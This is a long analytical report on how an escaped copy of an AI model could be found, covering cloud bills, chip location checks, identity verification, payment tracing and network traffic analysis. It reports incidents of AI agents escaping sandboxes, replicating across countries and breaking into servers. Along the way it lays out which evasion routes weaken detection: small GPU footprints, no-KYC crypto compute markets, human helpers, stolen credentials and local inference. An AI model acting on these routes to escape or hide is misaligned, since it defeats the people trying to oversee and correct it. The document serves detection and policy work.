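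For years, criminals have hijacked other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, and a hijacked GPU costs its owner about the same whether it is mining or running a language model. These thefts are probably the best real-world evidence of how people would notice an escaped copy running on somebody else's hardware.

Sometimes a security system raises the alarm, as reportedly happened with the ROME agent. Otherwise, the owner may find out from the bill. Microsoft has seen cryptocurrency-mining attacks cost organisations more than $300,000 in computing fees. At the rent assumed above, a copy running on eight GPUs would take 17 months to run up the same bill.

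Cloud companies can notice unusual usage and still take months to stop it. In 2021, Charles Parks, who later pleaded guilty to wire fraud, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies to mine cryptocurrency and did not pay for it. According to US prosecutors, the scheme ran from January to August, and Parks deflected the companies' questions about his odd usage and unpaid balances. He used over $14,000 of computing a day on average, about 25 times what a copy of an AI running on eight GPUs would need.

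Thieves also take over cloud accounts to use the AI models that a cloud company hosts. In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that one such attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if it went unnoticed. Most companies should notice a bill like that within days. Running the escaped copy in the table would cost about one-eightieth as much.

Thieves like these are easier to notice because they benefit from taking as much as they can. A miner who hijacks twice as many GPUs earns about twice as much. An escaped copy might also want more GPUs, to run faster or to run more copies of itself, and it would then start to look like a mining operation. But it could also keep running on only eight GPUs.

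Security teams can also search for known mining programs and for connections to the services through which miners pool their work. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that lists of known threats like these have worked better than automatic detection of anything unusual, of which he said, "We never really succeeded at that." Nobody has such a list for escaped AI models. The obvious item to put on it would be a program for running language models, but many legitimate servers already have one.

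Whether an owner would notice the cost depends on the size of their usual bill. An extra $17,500 would more than quadruple a monthly cloud bill of $5,000. It would add less than 0.2% to a bill of $10 million, and to find it somebody would have to check which team was responsible for each machine. An organisation that owns its GPUs gets no cloud bill for them. It might notice that its own jobs were running slowly, or that supposedly idle machines were using power, but a university cluster with spare capacity could host a copy for a long time before anyone noticed.

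### Privately owned chips

A copy could also run on hardware that a person has bought and set up for it, knowingly or not. No cloud company would then be watching the chips, so searchers would have to look for the hardware itself.

Sales records are the obvious starting point, since a few companies make nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, but experience with US export controls suggests that large numbers of chips go untracked. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. If a GPU costs $40,000, a deal of that size covers 2,500 of them, enough for over 300 copies of the eight-GPU model. Tracking that can miss 2,500 GPUs will not reliably find the eight that a single copy needs, especially when somebody could buy them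 legally and resell them.

Informants may be more useful than paperwork for finding the larger deals. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Those rewards could help expose a smuggler who supplied a copy with hardware, but a small, lawful sale would give an informant nothing to report.

Electricity companies could look for unusually high consumption. Eight GPUs at full power draw about as much as an electric shower, but they may do so all day. That would stand out in an ordinary home if anyone checked, but not in a factory or an office block. In a home, the GPUs would also produce a lot of heat and noise. An American house with a 200-amp supply can draw up to 48 kW, which is enough for sixteen GPUs. Seventy-two would need a larger connection, which leaves a record with the electricity supplier.

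Satellite images work only at a much larger scale than a single copy, which fits inside one cabinet in a building that can look like any other from above. A geospatial researcher interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases make it possible to track the construction of very large datacentres. Images might help find a 10-megawatt site that wasn't on any public list. A site that size could power about 9,000 GPUs, or more than 1,100 copies of the eight-GPU model.

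### Chips that report where they are

A more direct approach is to have each chip report its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key stored inside it, so another machine can't answer in its place. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 400 km on the round trip, so the chip must be within 200 km of the server.

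Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so a chip can seem further away than it is, but it can't seem closer as long as its key is secure. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near an approved site, while a slow one could mean that it has moved or that the network is busy. A limit of 200 km from a single server leaves a circle nearly as large as England, which is good enough to check which country a chip is in, at least away from borders. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, but searchers would need other records to find the building.

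In late 2025, Nvidia built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers decide whether to install it, and people who have smuggled chips or are hosting an escaped AI on purpose would presumably decline.

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had yet to pass the package then, but it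 has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act may not lead to delay-based checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a security mechanism. Eastland's sources say the bills changed little in the final negotiations. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text doesn't require inspections to be random, so owners could move chips before the inspectors arrived. She seems right, and the same weakness would let someone move a server hosting an escaped copy.

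The industry disagrees publicly about whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could do it. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account is easy to believe because Nvidia had already built an optional version, but a system that works for willing customers might still fail against people who want to defeat it.

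Even a reliable system would do little to find an escaped AI. The March text covers chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. More importantly, investigators can't tell what a chip is running from its location, as Rahman and Tajdari point out when they argue for monitoring workloads. If a copy rented a server in Virginia, the system would correctly locate the server's chips in Virginia without revealing that they were running the copy. The system would be more useful once investigators had some other reason to suspect a particular chip, because they could use its latest reply to determine which country's authorities to contact.

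## Can identity checks and payment records expose it?

A copy that rents GPUs has to open an account and pay for them, so the provider will have a name and payment records for it. An AI has no passport or bank history of its own, so a careful identity check should, in principle, expose it. But most cloud companies check their customers much less carefully than banks do, and mainly to make sure they get paid.

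### What happens when a customer signs up

A customer who wants to rent eight GPUs from a large cloud company enters a name, an email address and a phone number, and confirms the phone number with a code. The customer then adds a credit card or bank account, which the company checks with the bank. A business may also have to give a tax number. New accounts usually have a low GPU limit, so the customer has to request a higher one, and an employee or a program reviews the request.

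A bank-style KYC check adds proof of identity. The customer photographs a passport and then their own face, and software compares the two. The company screens the name against sanctions lists. If the customer is a business, the company looks it up in an official register and asks which people own it. After that, the company should keep watching for activity that doesn't fit what the customer told it.

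The records can be useful even if the name is false, because a copy still has to connect from somewhere and pay with money that came from somewhere. They typically include the payment details, the phone number, and the IP addresses (network addresses) from which the customer logged in.

The clearest warning sign would be a customer nobody can verify as a real person. The face might not match the document, or the named director might never have heard of the account. Groups of accounts that share a card or a device, or that signed up minutes apart and behave alike, would be another sign. Cloud companies already look for such groups because people open many accounts to collect free trial credit. A company that registered last month, has no visible staff and wants a lot of GPUs would also look odd, although many real AI startups fit that description.

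All of these are signs of fraud, but they don't show that the customer is an AI. A company that spots one will normally refuse the customer without asking who or what was applying, and the copy could then try somewhere else. A failed check therefore makes it harder for a copy to get GPUs, but does little to help find it unless somebody investigates the failure or compares it with failures at other companies.

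It is also unclear how long AI systems will keep failing identity checks. Models struggled with the KYC test in RepliBench, in which the AI Security Institute asked them to fool a simple system with a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated ID. In another test, they had to open an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. The best model in that study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now very old, so relying on those failures would be unwise.

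### From proposals to law

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government should make cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. They were mainly worried about companies training dangerous models, and about Chinese companies renting chips that they couldn't legally buy. The government would set a threshold and adjust it as technology changed. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above it and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chipmaker can't take back a chip it has sold. A cloud company could also cut off an escaped copy once somebody had found the account.

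The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, US cloud companies would have had to set up a customer identification programme, verify foreign customers' identities, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report certain transactions involving large AI models. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, compares these requirements to those in the financial industry. It adds that the proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services, which pass on a customer's traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else. That would have helped searchers, since a proxy might otherwise hide the address a copy connects from.

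The proposal's identity check would have been more likely to apply to an escaped copy than its AI reporting requirement. The check had no minimum size, so it would have covered a foreign customer renting a single GPU. The reports were about training, and the executive order behind them used a provisional threshold of 10^26 calculations, which eight H200s running at full speed would take about 400 years to reach.

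In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that the department has finalised it since. President Trump had revoked the order behind the AI reports that January, but the identity checks were based on an older order that did not depend on the revoked one.

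A newer US rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the aim is to stop people getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

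The rule counts as "significant" anything above 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, or 95 times what the eight-GPU copy needs. That is far too high to catch one copy, though it can be low for a company planning a large data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low because an earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, allowed companies to export more than twice as much without a licence. The new rule formally scraps the earlier one, along with its authorisation scheme for data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

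The rule might help indirectly. According to WilmerHale, an exporter counts as knowing about a violation if a foreign data centre won't or can't give it enough information to verify compliance. This gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their customers are. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions companies now have to consider, including who signed the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether there is an intermediary. Those would be good questions to ask about a suspected front for an AI. But the rule is about which country a company belongs to, so a small firm with American paperwork would attract little attention under it.

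The rule may not last in its present form, either. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and that data centres already serving the affected companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS previously supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it.

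The EU has no general equivalent. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that develop or deploy AI systems, but it doesn't make cloud companies verify who rents their GPUs. China has real-name rules for internet services, and Chinese cloud companies generally verify their customers' identities. India's written rules go furthest. Its computer emergency response team issued directions in 2022 that require cloud and data centre companies to record customers' validated names and addresses, the IP addresses they use and their purpose in hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves. The directions apply to rentals of any size, so they would cover a single copy, but a copy could avoid them by renting in another country.

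### Who gets through

Even a strict law may not cover every company that rents out GPUs. A large cloud company may also sell capacity to a reseller, which sells it on to somebody else. The cloud company can see the machine but knows only the reseller's name. The reseller knows the customer's name but may not be able to see what the machine is doing. The 2024 US proposal tried to close this gap by extending the checks to foreign resellers.

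Some small providers don't check customers' identities at all. Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, describes a marketplace that sells servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It requires no account, identity check or human registration. The marketplace is aimed at AI agents and offers a free template for an agent that monitors its own wallet, conserves resources when the balance runs low, and stops when the money runs out. Selling computing to software isn't sinister in itself, but a provider with no customer records can't tell investigators who rented a machine.

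These markets are small now. One provider that takes this kind of payment advertises hundreds of H100s, far fewer than a large cloud company has but more than enough to run one copy of the AI. As these markets grow, a law that covers only the largest companies will become less useful.

Companies that do check identities can still get it wrong. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should have identified their clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Some countries have tightened their rules since, but the experiment suggests that a company registration is weak evidence that a real person is behind it.

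An AI could also use a real person's identity, with or without that person's agreement. North Korean operatives have reportedly obtained remote IT jobs at more than 320 companies, often under borrowed or stolen American identities. Helpers in the United States kept the employers' laptops in their homes so that the workers appeared to be in the country. Hundreds of employers failed to notice, even though an employer has much more contact with its staff than a cloud company has with a customer.

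A willing helper is probably the hardest case for an identity check. If a real person with a real passport opens an account and lets an AI use it, every document is genuine. The person might do it for money, out of sympathy for the AI, or because they believe they are working for an ordinary remote employer. But police can find and question a helper, and the helper might change their mind. US authorities have prosecuted several people who housed laptops for North Korea. An escaped AI that relied on helpers would be harder to spot at sign-up but perhaps easier to trace once investigators had found one of them.

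### Labelling the honest agents

If the hidden AI is too hard to identify, another option is to label all the others. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommend doing this with agent identifiers. An agent identifier is a digital credential, like a number plate, that an AI agent presents whenever it connects to a service.

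A useful scheme needs an identifier that stays the same over time and across services, so that a hospital and a bank can tell they have dealt with the same agent. Ideally the identifier carries a cryptographic signature to make it hard to forge. It also needs a description of the agent, such as which model it uses, who runs it and what it has permission to do. If one agent starts another, the description can link the two. Somebody also has to run a registry that issues identifiers, confirms they are valid and cancels them when necessary.

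Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent and receives a signed credential that identifies the agent as the hospital's and authorises it to submit claims. An insurer can then check the credential before dealing with the agent. If the agent tried to download patient records from somewhere else, the credential would show that it was exceeding its permission. Some existing systems do less. Cloudflare's, for example, can show which organisation an agent represents but not which of its agents has connected.

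An escaped copy would have no reason to register. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that agents running on an attacker's own copy of a model would mostly stay unidentified. Their lack of an identifier could make them stand out, but this depends almost entirely on how many other agents have one. Suppose 10,000 agents connect to a service in a day and one of them is an escaped copy. If half of the honest agents carry identifiers, the copy is one of about 5,000 without. If 99.9% of them do, it is one of 11, few enough for one person to investigate in an afternoon.

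Nobody is close to 99.9%. The companies that run agents would have to issue identifiers and the services they visit would have to read them, and neither has much reason to go first. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest beginning with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks, where regulators already have some power and an attack would do the most damage. They think the scheme starts to be useful once a plurality of agents carry identifiers. That may be true for their main purpose, giving defenders more information about agents in general, but a plurality wouldn't be enough to make a single unlabelled agent suspicious.

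A service can only object to a missing agent identifier if it knows it is dealing with an agent, and a copy that used a website through an ordinary browser might pass for a person. To prevent this, services would have to ask people to prove they are human, which would be unpopular and bad for privacy. A copy might also hijack a legitimate agent and use its identifier, but the registry could afterwards cancel the identifier, and investigators could look up everywhere it had been used.

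### How a copy could pay its way

Someone has to pay the $17,500 monthly rent for eight GPUs. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, also from IAPS, examines how hacking agents could obtain the money and computing they need to operate independently. The methods include fraud, mining cryptocurrency on hijacked machines, and exploiting cloud infrastructure.

An agent could get some of its income legally, by doing freelance work, trading, finding software flaws for a reward, or asking for money. Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with a following on social media, received $50,000 in cryptocurrency from the investor Marc Andreessen, enough to pay for eight GPUs for almost three months. But that chatbot was a public art project with a human owner, so its success doesn't show that an AI in hiding could do the same. Asking strangers for money would also make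 an AI fairly easy to find.

Traditional finance is hard for an AI to use because a bank account has to belong to a person or a registered company. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification, so analysts expect an escaped AI to prefer cryptocurrency. Crime could bring in more than honest work, but the AI would have to disguise the source of the money before spending much of it through banks. Each extra account or intermediary leaves another record and involves another person or company that might become suspicious.

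An agent might also start collecting money before it escapes. An AI that runs part of a company's business could divert a little of the income to its own account. This is embezzlement, which ordinary accounting can catch. A developer that suspects an escape should therefore check its own books, and its customers', for payments that nobody can explain.

### Would the payments trigger a report?

Financial rules mostly work by amount, so it is worth comparing them with the copy's rent.

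| Rule | When it applies | Would the rent for eight GPUs trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| US report on large cash payments | more than $10,000 in cash in a day | No, since nobody pays a cloud company in cash |
| US bank's suspicious activity report | $5,000 or more, with grounds for suspicion | The amount is enough, but the payment has to look suspicious |
| US requirement to pass on the sender's details | transfers of $3,000 or more | Yes, for a monthly payment by bank wire or through a cryptocurrency exchange |
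| EU requirement to pass on details for cryptocurrency | any amount | Yes, if a regulated company sends or receives the payment |

The last two rules require companies to keep information that investigators can request later, but not to report it to the authorities. Only the suspicious activity report could alert anyone, and a technology company paying its cloud bill is very ordinary. US authorities also receive more than four million of these reports a year, so a single report would probably get little attention on its own.

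Splitting a payment to avoid a report is a crime in the US, and banks look for it. A copy that split its payments might draw more attention than one that paid its bill in one payment. An agent using a model through a paid service would be even less likely to trigger a report. At the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimated, it would spend about $2,250 a month, which is below every fixed amount in the table.

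Payment records are unlikely to reveal a copy that nobody is looking for. They are much more useful when investigators already have a lead, such as money stolen from a victim or a wallet address in the developer's logs from before the escape.

### Following a payment

To trace a bank payment, investigators ask the sender's bank which account received the money, then ask that account's bank where it went next. Every account should have a verified owner, but the owner may be a money mule, someone who passes on money for others and sometimes thinks it is a real job. Each step may need a court order, and if the next bank is abroad, the request can take months, while the money can move on in seconds.

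Most cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, record every payment on a public ledger called a blockchain, so an investigator can follow the money across borders without asking anyone's permission. But the ledger identifies users only by addresses, which are long strings of characters, so analysts group the addresses that seem to belong together. For example, if one payment draws on several addresses, the same person usually controls them all, because approving the payment requires the secret key for each address.

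To identify who controls a suspicious cryptocurrency address, investigators wait for its money to reach a company that checks its customers' identities. In most large economies, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money have to run these "know your customer" (KYC) checks. If money from the address arrives at an exchange, the police can ask who owns the receiving account. This is a problem for most criminals, who eventually want ordinary money to buy things like a house or a car.

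An escaped AI might not need an exchange. If it earned cryptocurrency and spent it on a marketplace that accepts it, the money would never have to pass through a verified account. However, the seller who received the rent should know which machine it paid for, which makes the seller more important to this search than the AI's supposed identity. Analysts can often find a seller's cryptocurrency address by making a small purchase and tracing the payment. They could then check whether the address they suspect has also paid that seller.

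Tracing the AI through payment records fails if the money passes through services that mix many people's payments, or through currencies that hide transaction details. It also fails if the seller keeps no records and doesn't cooperate.

### What past tracing has achieved

The results of real investigations depend a lot on how quickly someone reports the crime. In 2024, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money took on about 3,000 cases involving $848 million and got 66% of it frozen. The victims in these cases had come forward quickly enough for the team to try, so the rate for all fraud must be far lower.

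The theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows that money can be traced without being recovered. North Korean hackers laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that about 69% was still traceable and 28% no longer was. Companies had frozen only about 4%.

The 69% is the more relevant number for finding an escaped copy, since the aim is to follow the money to a machine. But it is surely too optimistic, because the Bybit theft was the largest in cryptocurrency history, and specialist companies around the world worked on it, partly for the rewards. Nobody would put that much effort into tracing $17,500 a month unless they already had good reason to think an AI was spending it.

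Tracing can also succeed after several years. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. In 2022, US authorities arrested a couple in New York and seized about 94,000 of them, after finding the secret keys in one suspect's online storage. Because the ledger is permanent, a mistake can still expose someone years later, but an escaped AI could keep running in the meantime.

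Freezing a copy's money might cut it off even if nobody had located it. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the tokens at any address without knowing who owns it. If investigators found a copy's wallet, they could use a freeze to stop it from paying rent, and the provider would presumably turn off its machine soon afterwards. But the freeze would also warn the copy that somebody was looking for it, and a copy with several wallets could keep using the others.

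### What if it steals everything?

Identity checks and payment records may not expose an AI that can hack, because it doesn't need its own account or any money. It could run on somebody else's GPUs, as the agents in Palisade's experiments did, or log in to a company's cloud account with a stolen password. In the second case, the KYC record would describe the victim. IAPS's analysts consider stolen cloud credentials one of the easiest ways for a hacking agent to get computing power.

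A copy that steals computing power to avoid these checks creates victims who can complain. A company that pays for GPUs it didn't use has a reason to investigate, unlike a cloud provider whose customer pays on time. Stolen access also tends not to last, because the owner changes the password or the cloud company notices the extra usage. The copy would then have to steal again, giving someone another chance to notice.

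Each additional theft makes the copy more likely to be found. If each theft has a 10% chance of leading someone to the copy, the chance that at least one of ten thefts does so is 65%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is about 10%. Nobody knows the real figure, but there is some reason for pessimism. The two victims that Anthropic reached after its models' break-ins hadn't noticed anything, and a copy on a neglected server might rarely need to steal again.

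People probably notice stolen money sooner than stolen computing, since many read their bank statements and few check what their servers are doing. If a copy rented cloud servers with a stolen card, the card's owner would dispute the charge, the bank would take the money back from the cloud company, and the company would close the account. That would usually happen within a month or two.

A complaint about card fraud would probably not expose the AI. The bank would record the fraud, the cloud company would record a bad customer, and neither would have reason to ask what had been running on the machine. Cloud companies normally delete the servers of customers they have banned. If one of those servers held an escaped model, the company would be destroying the weight file, which is the best possible evidence. Keeping a copy of the disk when a large GPU rental ends in fraud would cost very little,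 and it would let investigators compare the copy with a developer's original.

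## What can network traffic reveal?

An escaped copy that steals its computing power doesn't need a bank account, but its weights must still move from the developer's machines to someone else's. They travel over a network unless a person carries them out on a drive. Every packet sent over a network carries a destination address, so the transfer may be the one event in an escape that gives investigators a place to look.

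### How long the weights take to leave

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send one.

| Connection speed | 119 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 1.6 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 11 days | 93 days |

The largest model in the Palisade experiments was 119 GB, and Mistral Large 4 is roughly a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the transfer times, though the copy would probably be a bit less capable.

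Developers can slow the transfer by limiting how much data the machines that hold the weights may send out. This disrupts normal service little, because a language model's usual output is small. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so a server producing 10,000 tokens a second generates about 3.5 GB of plain text a day. At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take more than nine months. If the developer allowed ten times the normal amount, it would still take about a month. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.

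A limit on the whole company's output would be much weaker. A thousand such servers generate about 3.5 TB a day, so a terabyte leaving over a week would raise the total by only 4%. The developer therefore has to count the data separately for each machine and each destination. It also needs a list of the places it sends weights on purpose, such as the cloud companies that host its models.

The limits also have to cover every route out of the network. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in July through an internal package service. A record made at the edge of the company's network would have shown that service as the sender, and staff would have needed a second set of records to trace the traffic to the agents' machines.

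### What connection records could show afterwards

Many network operators keep flow records, which list the two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent for each connection, but not the contents. After a suspected escape, the developer could search these records for any outside address that received roughly as much data as the AI's weights contain.

Large networks often record only a sample of their traffic, perhaps one packet in a thousand. A sample like that could easily miss a short visit to a website, but a one-terabyte transfer takes about 670 million packets, so the sample would include about 670,000 of them.

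Investigators have to search the records before they are deleted. India's 2022 directions, for example, require companies to keep system logs for 180 days. That would cover the three months Anthropic took to find its April incident, but not the seven months it took to find its January incident.

The address that received the weights will often belong to a cloud company, which can look up which customer was using it at the time. The AI may not stay on that first machine, but moving on takes another transfer of about the same size, so investigators could look for one leaving that machine and repeat the process. When Palisade's model copied itself across four countries, each step would have created records like these, if the companies providing the hardware kept them. A copy that moved in several pieces would be harder to follow.

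All of this rests on arithmetic and ordinary network practice rather than on a real case.

### What encryption leaves visible

Once the copy is running, most of its traffic will use TLS, the standard encryption for the web. Someone watching the network can't read the contents but can see which addresses are communicating, when, and how much they send. The encrypted data is almost exactly as long as the original, because TLS adds only a small constant amount.

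A computer that contacts a website by name usually looks up the address first in the domain name system (DNS), and whoever runs the lookup service can keep a record. Some companies collect these records into databases that show which names pointed to which addresses in the past. Websites that use TLS also need a certificate, and the companies that issue certificates publish them in open logs.

Bollinger and colleagues want investigators to use both kinds of record to look for AI systems spreading across the internet. One of their interviewees, a machine learning engineer, thought agents might reveal themselves by favouring certain domain names or cloud companies, or by leaving misplaced emojis in routine system checks. Another pointed out that agents increasingly write new infrastructure for each deployment, so there may be no shared pattern to find. The bigger limitation is that a copy needs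 a domain name and a certificate only to let others connect to it. It can browse the web and send email through other people's services without either.

Software that opens an encrypted connection also leaves a trace, because it starts by listing the encryption options it supports. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how the fingerprinting methods JA3 and JA4 use this list to identify the software library. A website might notice, for example, that a visitor claiming to use Chrome is really a Python script. But huge numbers of scripts share the same few libraries. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Jarad and Bicakci used JA4 to detect malicious bots, but their method only separates bots from people. An agent that controls a real copy of Chrome would presumably have Chrome's fingerprint.

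### Recognising AI from the size and timing of packets

Language models write one token at a time, and most services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready, so the sizes of the encrypted packets reveal roughly how long each token is. Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and to infer the topic of 53%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic from a chatbot's encrypted replies. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained classifiers to find the money laundering questions using the size and timing of the encrypted replies. They tested 28 models this way.

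Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. A classifier that can find every target without a false alarm scores 100%, and one that guesses scores about 50% in this test. In the paper's results, the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for a case where only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic. For 17 models, they expected to find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They rightly advise reading this projection conservatively. With 11,716 background questions, even a test with no false positives couldn't rule out a false positive rate of about 1 in 4,000, which would produce more false alarms than real hits.

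The researchers tested three defences: adding text of random length to each packet, sending several tokens at once, and inserting dummy packets. Each lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Sending at least five tokens at once removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested it on. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined or never replied. All the measurements were made before these fixes and on models that are now old, so the same classifiers would probably do worse today. Fixes that protect users from eavesdroppers also leave less information for anyone trying to find an AI this way.

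Whisper Leak infers what a user is asking about, not which model is answering. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) comes closer to identifying the model with AgentPrint, a method for working out which agent somebody is using. Agents' traffic looks alike in ordinary chat, so the researchers had each agent suggest requests that suited its abilities, such as summarising a video or building a website. They then looked for patterns across short time slices of the encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score as 0.866, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found. The paper also cites a larger benchmark in which a classifier identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each model.

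Traffic can also reflect what an agent is doing. In one example from *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, the Claude Code harness used a DeepSeek model to answer a question. Bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step in the task.

If a copy of a model escaped, the developer could run the original, record its traffic, and train a classifier to detect the same patterns elsewhere. The copy's hardware and harness would affect the timing of its traffic, so the classifier would probably perform worse than in the experiments.

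The more serious problem is that most of these methods need traffic between a user and a model on another machine. If an escaped copy's harness and weights are on the same server, its tokens never cross the outside network. An observer would see only the traffic from the copy's actions, such as loading web pages or sending commands to other machines. The classifiers might still work if the harness and weights were on different computers, or if people were chatting with the copy.

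### Is watching inference endpoints the most reliable method?

The Arcadia study's claim that traffic to inference endpoints is the most reliable sign comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director who called watching the addresses of inference providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". He argues that frontier models need so much hardware that only a few companies run them at scale. An agent that relies on one of these models has to send every step of its reasoning to one of those companies, whose addresses are known.

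*Detecting Shadow AI* suggests a rule for finding agents that rely on an outside language model service. A company could flag any program on its own computers that looks up the address of such a service and then opens a command line. A single alert would be worth investigating on a payroll server that isn't expected to use AI, but a programmer's laptop might trigger the rule all day. This monitoring can also miss agents inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one.

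Bollinger and colleagues concede that even for rented models, the amount of traffic is not a reliable sign, because so many developers use these services legitimately. Only unusual scale or timing would stand out.

Bollinger and colleagues are too optimistic about who could monitor network traffic. They list this among the methods that open-source investigators could use without help from AI companies or security agencies. But an outside analyst can't see which addresses a stranger's computer contacts, although the network's owner, the internet provider and the inference provider can. Elsewhere in the study, Bollinger and colleagues compare the method to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, which seems more accurate.

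The argument fails for a self-exfiltrated model, which can reason on GPUs it has rented or hijacked as bare machines. Its server's traffic looks like that of any other rented server. Bollinger and colleagues themselves describe the outside traces of an agent that runs entirely on its operator's hardware as "close to zero".

There are two exceptions. A copy might rent a commercial model for some of its work, perhaps because its own hardware was slow. It might also create its own endpoint, with one server holding the weights and answering requests from harnesses on other machines. Searchers could scan the internet for that server. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 openly reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for running language models. Searchers could in principle send each one a question and compare its answer with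 the missing model's, although doing so without the owner's permission may be illegal in some countries. This method would not work on a server that required a password.

### Tracing copies that work together

Copies that divided up their work would probably need to communicate. The closest precedent is the botnet, a network of hijacked computers that receive commands from a criminal. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected a spreading agent to produce similar network traffic.

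Investigators often start with one infected machine and watch where it connects. If it keeps contacting the same unfamiliar address, that address may be the command server, and other machines that contact it are probably infected as well.

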